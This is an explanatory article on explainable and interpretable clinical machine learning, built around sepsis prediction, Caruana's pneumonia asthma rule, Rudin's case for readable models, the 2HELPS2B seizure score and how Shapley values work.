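# Explainability and interpretability in clinical machine learning, and the argument that the human body is itself a black box

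## What "explainable", "interpretable" and "black box" mean for a clinical model

A clinical model is a program that turns a patient's data into a prediction or recommendation for the people giving care. Developers now build many of these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit the known outcomes in past patients' records. People often cannot follow how the finished function gets from a patient's data to an answer. Many clinicians, ethicists and regulators hold that such a model should not guide care unless someone can understand why it gives its answers. Others reply that medicine has long used treatments and tests that nobody can fully explain. A member of the team that built Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University, made this argument by calling the human body a black box.

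*Sepsis Definitions* (Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart, 2017) describes a 55-year-old man who comes to an emergency department after two days of severe abdominal pain. His temperature is 38.6 °C and his heart rate is 110. His white cell count is high, his urine shows an infection, and his blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is 4 mmol/L. Suppose that the hospital's computer also displays a model's estimate that he has a 0.72 probability of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's own organs. The doctor will want to know why the model singled out this patient, and the answer she can get depends on how the model works.

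### The vocabulary

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls a model a black box when people cannot understand, at an ordinary human level, the function that relates its inputs to its output. The function may have too many parameters, or combine and transform them in complicated ways. Even a simple formula can be a black box if a company refuses to publish it.

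An interpretable model uses a function that a person can read. It may be a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, or a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. Doctors used such functions long before machine learning. The SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, which a committee of specialists drew up in the early 1990s, give one point each for an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, a breathing rate above 20 or low carbon dioxide in the blood, and an abnormal white cell count. The man in the emergency department breathes exactly 20 times a minute, so he scores three out of four. His temperature, pulse and white cell count fully explain the score, and the doctor can check it by hand.

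A post hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Usually, a second algorithm fits a simpler function *g* to a set of outputs from the black-box function *f*. Often *g* holds only for patients who closely resemble the patient in question. The doctor then sees which inputs weigh most in *g*, such as lactate followed by heart rate. Other methods colour the regions of a scan that most affected the output, or show what change in the data would have changed the answer. In every case *f* still makes the prediction. Babic and colleagues point out that *g* cannot match *f* perfectly, because then there would be no difference between them.

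An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computed. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy. If the model is wrong about the patient, a perfectly faithful explanation gives the true reasons for a wrong answer. Babic and colleagues doubt that post hoc explanations yield any real understanding.

Many authors use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented to people in terms they understand. This definition covers both a SIRS score and a post hoc explanation of a black box. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton uses "interpretability" for the whole subject and divides it into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else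 people can learn from it. A hospital that asks a supplier for "explainable AI" could therefore receive either a transparent model or a black box with post hoc explanations.

Transparency comes in degrees. The strictest is what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input and each weight make sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will reach a single solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network (a function built from layers of simple connected units) could be more transparent. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of influenza risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether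 the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

### What people want when they ask for an explanation

Developers judge most models by a score computed only from the model's predictions and the correct answers on test cases. Lipton argues that people who still ask for an explanation must want something the score doesn't measure. He finds several such goals in the literature, and they are not always consistent with one another.

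Trust is the most common reason for wanting an interpretable model, and the vaguest. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, accuracy figures should be enough. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which patients the model gets wrong. Following a model that errs only where doctors also err does little extra harm. But if a model errs where doctors would have been right, they may over-rely on it, which means following its wrong advice instead of their own correct judgement.

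Some researchers hope to learn about causes by interpreting a model, although these models learn only associations. Others worry about dataset shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes the training data a poor guide to present cases, and hope that looking inside a model will show where it stops being reliable. A doctor may just want more information than a number, and Lipton notes that displaying similar past cases could provide it without showing how the model works. People who worry about discrimination want to know whether a patient's race influenced the result, which they cannot learn from the model's overall accuracy.

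An interpretable model does not necessarily satisfy these wishes. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, observes that linear models are no better than neural networks at telling causes from coincidences. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee". Reading a model may give a doctor good reason to distrust it.

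Different people also want different things from an explanation. A list of the model's five most influential inputs might help a developer a good deal but a patient hardly at all. A developer wants to find faults, and can use a technical explanation that would be useless on a ward. A clinician has to combine the model's output with what she knows from the bedside, and is morally and legally responsible for what she then does. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in its 2018 version, suggests that a doctor's explanation can teach a patient about the illness. A patient may also want, like a rejected loan applicant, to find the mistaken premise and have the decision changed. A regulator needs grounds for judging whether a model is safe and fair, and a way to establish who is responsible when it fails. Lipton adds that where the law lets people contest a decision, an explanation has to make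 claims that someone could show to be false, and there has to be a procedure for changing the decision if they are.

### How the demand arose

The demand for explanations is older than today's machine-learning models. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, which means that people wrote its knowledge as if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, written by MYCIN's developers, says that its explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in programming code. The team then had the program translate its rules into English. Later, when MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it, and type WHY again to follow the reasoning up to its final goal. The doctor could also type HOW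 to follow the other branches down.

These explanations showed the actual rules that MYCIN used, but its developers still judged some of the explanations inadequate. One large problem was that the rules left out the mechanism, the chain of causes by which a disease or treatment affects the body. A doctor could therefore see which rule MYCIN had applied without learning why it was true. Clancey, a member of the team, argues in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models can justify the rules.

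Lipton complained in 2017 that researchers kept citing sceptical doctors, though few had asked doctors what they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe had done so in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), which asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last, at −0.45. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and a doctor who tolerates an occasional error may still care a great deal about the error rate. Even so, the survey shows that physicians wanted computers to explain their decisions before neural networks became common.

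Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produces no written rules to display, but it proved especially good at reading images. Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* cites the first AI-aided diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The diagnosis uses only photographs of the eye. Official bodies then began calling for explanations. The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and, as the medical magazine Proto (2021) reports, went on to advocate a "right to explanation". Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether the regulation contains such a right. Britain's Royal Society published a policy brief in favour of explanations, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on benchmarks for them.

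### How to measure whether a model is right

Researchers can measure how often a model is wrong without knowing how it works inside. Validation means testing a model on patients it was not trained on, and external validation uses patients from another place or time. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's alerts that are correct, and it is often the most important figure for the person who has to respond to the alerts.

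In a group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40 of the 50 septic patients. It would also flag 10% of the other 950, which makes 95 false alerts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, about 30%, although both of the model's headline figures look respectable. The reason is that healthy patients so outnumber septic ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition,

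positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The same model's alerts would be right 47% of the time on a ward where 10% of patients have sepsis, but about 7% of the time on a ward where 1% do.

Most models produce a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, so when the condition is rare, a large majority of alerts can be false even if the AUROC is high.

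In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well several bedside scores predicted death within 28 days among 516 emergency patients with suspected infection. SIRS had an AUROC of 0.686. SOFA-2, the 2025 revision of a score that grades the failure of six organ systems, had an AUROC of 0.863. At its usual threshold of two points, SIRS flagged 92% of the patients who died, but of the 319 patients it flagged, 45 (14%) died.

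### Sepsis and its disputed diagnosis

The worked example assumed that we know which 50 patients have sepsis, but sepsis is much harder to establish than death. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose guidelines doctors use internationally, states that sepsis is a clinical diagnosis which no single test should rule in or out. Doctors have to judge whether the patient has an infection, whether organs are failing, and whether the infection is the cause. They must also judge quickly, because the campaign recommends giving antibiotics ideally within an hour when sepsis is probable, and within three hours when sepsis is possible, the patient is not in shock and concern about infection persists.

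The official definition of sepsis has changed repeatedly. The original required an infection and two SIRS points. The current one, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and requires a suspected infection with an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. Kalantari and colleagues applied three sets of criteria to the man with abdominal pain. He had septic shock under the US government's rules at the time, severe sepsis under the 2012 international guidelines, and no sepsis under Sepsis-3. For Sepsis-3 they used a shortened bedside version of the score, but the full score would probably have given the same result, since it does not include lactate and his other results showed little sign of organ failure.

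The revision of SOFA has again changed which patients count as having sepsis. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions of the score to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection. About 7% had sepsis only by the new score and 3.5% only by the old one, so the diagnosis of roughly one patient in ten depended on which version the hospital used.

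Experts also disagree when they apply the same definition. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, sent five written cases to specialists, most of them in intensive care, and 94 replied. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. All but one of the physicians recognised severe sepsis or septic shock in a case that the researchers had made unmistakable, but they split almost evenly on two of the other four. In one of those two, 34% of the physicians diagnosed septic shock and 30% found no form of sepsis or inflammatory response. Each case described the whole hospital stay, so early uncertainty cannot explain the disagreement. Physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed no better than the rest. Only about one in six of the physicians contacted took part, though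 there is no obvious reason why that would have exaggerated the disagreement.

A sepsis model learns from past records labelled as sepsis or not, and its testers use the same kind of label to judge its alerts. In Qin and colleagues' hospital, 319 patients had sepsis by SIRS and 269 by the original SOFA score, but only 232 by both. An alert for any of the 87 patients who met only the SIRS definition would be counted as correct if the labels came from SIRS, but as a false alarm if they came from SOFA.

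## The case for models a clinician can read

Past records can mislead a model through disputed labels, and also because they show how patients fared after doctors had treated them. A model that ignores the treatment can badly misjudge who is in danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how this nearly happened with pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Of the several kinds of model the researchers trained, neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. On a second dataset the difference was only about 0.02.

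The project also trained a less accurate model made of written rules. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that the team showed the rule to its doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals had usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients whom intensive care had been saving.

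Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients came from the same records and the asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. On the test records, a model that predicts 5% will look accurate, while one that predicts 25%, the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to send someone home, will look badly wrong. Testing the model at other hospitals would not help much either if they also send asthmatics to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed the error, but only by putting asthmatics at risk.

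In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana adds that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose the care.

The researchers could not read the neural networks but assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct the error by changing a single weight.

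### Reading and correcting a curve

Logistic regression gives each numerical input one weight, so the risk can only rise steadily or fall steadily as the input increases. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second pneumonia dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of model. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

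Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[*y*] is the probability of death. Each *x* is one input, such as age or temperature, and each *f* is a curve that turns that input into a risk score. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. The function *g* converts a probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale on which the scores can be added. Since each curve depends on only one input, a clinician can look at it as an ordinary graph.

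About one patient in ten died, which gives a baseline of roughly −2.2. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient of 86, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If all the other scores are zero, the total is −0.85, and the predicted probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. The doctor can see that the fever accounts for most of the increase.

She can also question the curves. The age curve is flat until 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off in the late eighties. It dips after 100, which would mean the very oldest patients are safer. The dataset contains very few people of that age, so Caruana and colleagues suspect the dip comes from overfitting, in which a model picks up chance features of its training data. A developer can remove the dip by requiring that the curve never fall.

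The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A clinician can set the asthma score to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not push predictions up or down overall. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since the model could shift some of its effect to related inputs such as wheezing. None of these changes gives the correct risk for an asthmatic treated at home, because the records contain little evidence about it, so the clinician has to rely on medical judgement.

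Reading the other curves turned up more problems. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to be protective, and Caruana and colleagues again suspect earlier or more aggressive care as the cause. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for any rate that was normal or unmeasured.

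The full version of the model adds scores for pairs of inputs, which a clinician can view as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and has 56 terms in all, few enough for someone with patience to read them all. A second model in the same paper, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can still inspect any single term or list the terms that contribute most to one patient's prediction, but the whole model is far too long to be simulatable in Lipton's sense.

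### Rudin's general argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision has serious consequences, developers should normally build an interpretable model from the start instead of adding post hoc explanations to a black box. Such explanations, she argues, are never entirely faithful to the model. Many of her examples come from the criminal courts, but the reasoning also applies to hospitals.

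American judges use a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The formula ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know the formula leaves it out. Similarly, a doctor may know something about a patient that may not be in the record. Unless she can see what the model has already counted, she may count that fact twice or leave it out.

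COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If the person filling in the form has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 6% for a form with six inputs. This argument is weaker when hospital software takes its inputs directly from the patient's record, although the record may also be wrong.

Rudin's medical example is a neural network for reading chest X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was responding to the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She says an interpretable model would have made the fault obvious, but concedes that an explained black box would have too, which weakens the example as an argument against post hoc methods.

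She also blames commercial incentives. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced three short rules, using age, sex and previous offences, that predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Nobody can charge much for three published rules, but a company can sell a secret model and does not necessarily suffer the consequences when a prediction is wrong.

Rudin suggests two possible policies. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She accepts that this could discourage useful commercial work if governments applied it too broadly. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Hospitals could then compare the black box with interpretable alternatives before buying it.

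### Scoring a patient by hand

A points score is the simplest additive model, because each finding adds a small whole number. Doctors have devised hundreds of them, and SIRS works in much the same way. Rudin and her colleague Berk Ustun wrote an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that finds the points from data. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that make the following sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

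The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy on the training data she will give up to remove one input. The search for such a score is hard even for a computer, and Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build one by hand.

The University of Wisconsin's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* reports that RiskSLIM produced a score called 2HELPS2B. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), including Rudin, introduced the score for critically ill patients in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. These patients can have seizures without convulsions, which doctors detect with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Recording continuously takes staff and money, so the hospital has to decide how long to record.

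A hypothetical patient is unconscious after a brain haemorrhage, and her family reports that she had a seizure at home. The first hour of her EEG shows sharp discharges over one side of the brain, repeating once a second, and some isolated spikes. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for scoring her seizure risk.

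| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief runs of rhythmic activity faster than 4 per second, lasting under 10 seconds | 2 | 0 |
| One of three repeating patterns, including periodic discharges on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 | 0 |
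| A history of seizures | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3 and 73% for 4. This patient scores 3, so her risk is about 50%. Struck (2020) recommends at least 24 hours of recording for anyone who scores 2 or more. If a relative later explains that the woman had only fainted, the doctor can subtract a point, which lowers the risk to 27% but doesn't change the recommendation. The doctor can also see that the score doesn't include the haemorrhage, and can decide how much weight to give it.

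Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reports an AUROC of 0.819 from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients. Hsiao and colleagues tried the score on 670 shorter, routine recordings at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 and all five that scored 4 or more.

A specialist still has to read the EEG first. The doctor can follow the arithmetic because the specialist has already turned thousands of electrical measurements into a few medically meaningful answers.

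### Whether readability costs accuracy

Many researchers assume that a more complex model will be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so, and her case is strongest for tabular records, in which every column already means something to a doctor. Caruana and colleagues compared the AUROC of five methods in 2015:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
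|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The last two methods combine large numbers of decision trees and are hard to read. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with the better of them on returns to hospital. The comparison contains no neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. On the project's other dataset, the team would have lost 0.09 by choosing logistic regression. Much of the accuracy that readable models seemed to give up may have been lost by fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

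Rudin adds that comparing models on a fixed dataset leaves out part of the benefit of interpretable ones. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained far more by reading its models, correcting the mistakes this revealed in the data, and retraining.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect good interpretable models. A finite dataset often allows many different models to perform almost equally well, a collection she calls a Rashomon set. She conjectures that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. This gives developers a reason to look for such a model but no guarantee of finding one. The argument is weaker where one kind of model clearly outperforms the rest. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) argues that readable algorithms cannot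 adequately model many real problems.

Rudin's case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist and a curve for each pixel would be useless. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks that regression models and decision trees are unlikely to match deep learning on images. He sees more promise in hybrids that build a readable part into a neural network. Rudin helped to develop one such design, in which the network compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities. A user can see which comparisons produced the answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from, though her example is identifying birds.

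A team that included Rudin later applied the idea to breast lesions on mammograms, using radiologists' outlines to train the network to focus on the relevant parts of the image. Grote reports that the radiologists had an AUROC of 0.91 and the model scored about seven points lower. He notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would compare, so this result does not show whether, or by how much, the readable design lowered performance.

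Grote also questions whether the accuracy of black-box models is always worth having. Some networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text printed on the image or on the position of the patient's shoulders. A model that cannot use such clues may perform better at another hospital, even if it scores lower on the original test.

There is less evidence on free text. Grote says deep learning has a large lead on standard language tests. The model of returns to hospital used doctors' notes, but only as summaries, alongside laboratory results and other inputs. All these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, and deep learning has improved a great deal since then. The comparisons support Rudin on tabular records with meaningful columns, but they do not show that a hospital could now give up black boxes for scans or notes without losing accuracy.

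### Whether the more accurate model helps patients more

When the simpler model is less accurate, the philosopher Alex London regards a blanket preference for it as a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that preferring the more accurate model may itself be a lethal prejudice. They argue that a diagnostic model helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output, so a less accurate model may do more good if clinicians use it better.

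Suppose doctors would miss an illness in 100 patients. A black box flags 90 of them, but the doctors act on half of its alerts, so 45 patients benefit. A readable model flags 80, the doctors act on 70% of its alerts, and 56 benefit. If the doctors acted on the same share of alerts from both models, the black box would help more patients. The case for readable models therefore depends on evidence that being able to read a model changes what doctors do.

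Hatherley and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People do this more when they have expertise, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. The paper also cites interviews with pathologists, some of whom cared less about accuracy because they only wanted a program to point out suspicious areas for them to judge.

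This makes the argument plausible but does not show that patients do better with readable models. Doctors who act on more of a model's alerts will also act on more of its false ones. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if clinicians' dislike of black boxes is a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it, because a model can only help if clinicians use it. That could equally be a reason to change clinicians' minds. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that accuracy should not automatically decide the choice of model, not that black boxes should be banned. Grote, who favours interpretable models, agrees that their clinical benefit still needs to be shown.

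### What a readable model can hide

Grote finds the boundary between interpretable models and models explained afterwards blurry. A developer can build a map of the important image regions into the last layers of a network or add one afterwards, and Grote asks whether the built-in map is any more faithful. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that even models called interpretable need explaining. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to spot faults in quite simple models because they were given too much information.

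A readable model may also mislead a doctor about causes. Caruana and colleagues give this warning about their own curves, which can change with the choice of other inputs, like the weight on vaccination in the influenza model. In the age curve, the risk of death jumps slightly at 67. They suggest that retirement may have altered people's activity or health insurance. This explanation is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the jump could also reflect overfitting or something missing from the records.

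The asthma rule attracted attention because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. A false pattern that matched their expectations would give them no reason to question it. Even surprising patterns can go unnoticed. The researchers of the 1990s had readable models and still did not recognise the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease. Grote observes that medical knowledge is often too incomplete to settle whether a relationship is causal or spurious. The pneumonia curve has another jump at age 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or by chance. Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump remains.

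## The case for adding explanations to black-box models, and whether the explanations are accurate

A hospital can use a black-box model and add a post hoc explanation where a readable model would be less accurate, as may be the case for scans or free text. Supporters accept that the explanation only approximates what the model computed, but argue that it can still help a doctor decide whether to believe the answer. Critics reply that a convincing approximation may be worse than no explanation. Researchers have also tested how closely the common explanation methods follow the models they are supposed to explain.

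### Why explain a model afterwards

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare clinical models with laboratory tests. A doctor who orders a blood test can learn which chemical reactions produce the result, but nobody can explain why this sample gave this number. For a clinical model, post hoc methods can rank inputs by their importance across all patients and identify those that mattered for one patient. Amann and colleagues think the general ranking may be enough for some uses, but others will regularly need explanations of individual results to keep patients safe.

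Amann and colleagues expect individual explanations to be valuable when the doctor and the model disagree. For example, a model trained mainly on younger adults might give an 88-year-old man a low probability of sepsis, with an explanation showing that his normal temperature lowered the score. His doctor knows that very old patients with serious infections often have no fever, so she has a specific reason to overrule the model and can report the fault to the developer. Explanations can help doctors spot systematic errors in this way, such as those that arise when the training data don't represent the patient. Amann and colleagues concede that random errors are much harder to spot and will probably go unnoticed if the doctor agrees with the model.

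Amann and colleagues also make an ethical case for explanations, based on doctors' duty to avoid harm. Because methods now exist that reveal at least the main factors behind a prediction, they argue that leaving those methods out knowingly weakens a doctor's ability to catch misclassified patients. Patients may also need explanations. For example, a patient who values relief from suffering over a longer life needs to know whether a model's recommendations are meant only to prolong survival. This example is weaker than it seems, because a developer can say what outcome a model is designed to improve without explaining any of its predictions. Amann and colleagues conclude that good performance is sufficient by itself only where no explanation is possible.

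Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, grant that explanations can be wrong and that users can misread them. They answer that every technology can fail, and that people can learn to allow for its failures. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, for example, but few people see that as a reason to abandon significance testing. They add that developers can discard a model before an expensive trial if an explanation shows that it relies on clinically implausible inputs. They don't want explanations to replace trials, and they recommend a simple, readable model whenever one will do.

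*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), published in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, gives the most direct defence of approximation. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements, and scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. According to Hatherley and colleagues, a doctor mainly needs a functional understanding of the model, which includes being able to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations improved people's ability to do this, and a study in which radiologists did better with heat maps.

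Hatherley and colleagues add that a good justification need not be the real cause of a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure and blames the budget, although his real concern is his own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it. Similarly, a high lactate and low blood pressure might justify treating a patient for sepsis even if the model relied on something else. They acknowledge, however, that the manager wouldn't change his mind if the money turned up. A doctor who assumes the model used the listed reasons would likewise expect the predicted risk to fall when the lactate falls, and it might not. If she uses an explanation to predict how the model will behave, it has to be reasonably faithful to the model.

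Comparing models with human experts doesn't settle the matter either. If a colleague's stated reasons often have little to do with how he reaches a diagnosis, that is a good reason to judge him by his diagnostic record.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

For models that use patient records, a popular method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its members according to what each one contributed. In SHAP the inputs are the team and the change in risk is the winnings. The credit φᵢ that goes to input *i* is

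φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The number of inputs in *S* is |S|, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when the model also receives *i*. If the model receives its inputs one at a time, the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is the average change that *i* makes over all the orders.

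For example, a model might predict the risk of sepsis from two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. It predicts a risk of 0.10 when both are normal, 0.20 when only lactate is high, 0.15 when only blood pressure is low, and 0.45 when lactate is high and blood pressure is low. For simplicity, this example treats any input the model has not yet received as normal.

| Order | Change from lactate | Change from blood pressure |
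|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The two credits add up to 0.35, the difference between the patient's risk of 0.45 and the baseline of 0.10. The doctor learns that both findings raised the prediction, and that lactate raised it somewhat more. If the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate without any infection, the doctor has a reason to trust the prediction less.

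She might then subtract the 0.20 credited to lactate and conclude that the model would have predicted a risk of 0.25 without the high lactate, when it would have predicted 0.15. Most of the added risk in this model comes from the combination of the two findings, and the Shapley values split that joint effect equally between them without showing that it exists. A different model could predict 0.30 for high lactate alone, 0.25 for low blood pressure alone and 0.45 for both. Its Shapley values for this patient would be the same, 0.20 and 0.15, but for a patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure, the first model would predict a risk of 0.20 and the second 0.30.

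Shapley values also describe the model, not the illness. Applied to the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, they might well have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. That would have alerted a doctor who knew better, but another doctor might have concluded that asthma protects people.

In practice, software can only estimate the credits for most kinds of model, because the number of sets doubles with every input and a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. The software also needs to work out what the model would predict without a given input, and it often fills the gap with values from other patients. The credits then depend on which patients are used, and some of the resulting combinations may never occur in a real person. Cinà and colleagues mention that people can exploit this to fool SHAP. For instance, a developer could build a model that discriminates against real patients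 but not in the artificial cases, so that the explanation hides the discrimination. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

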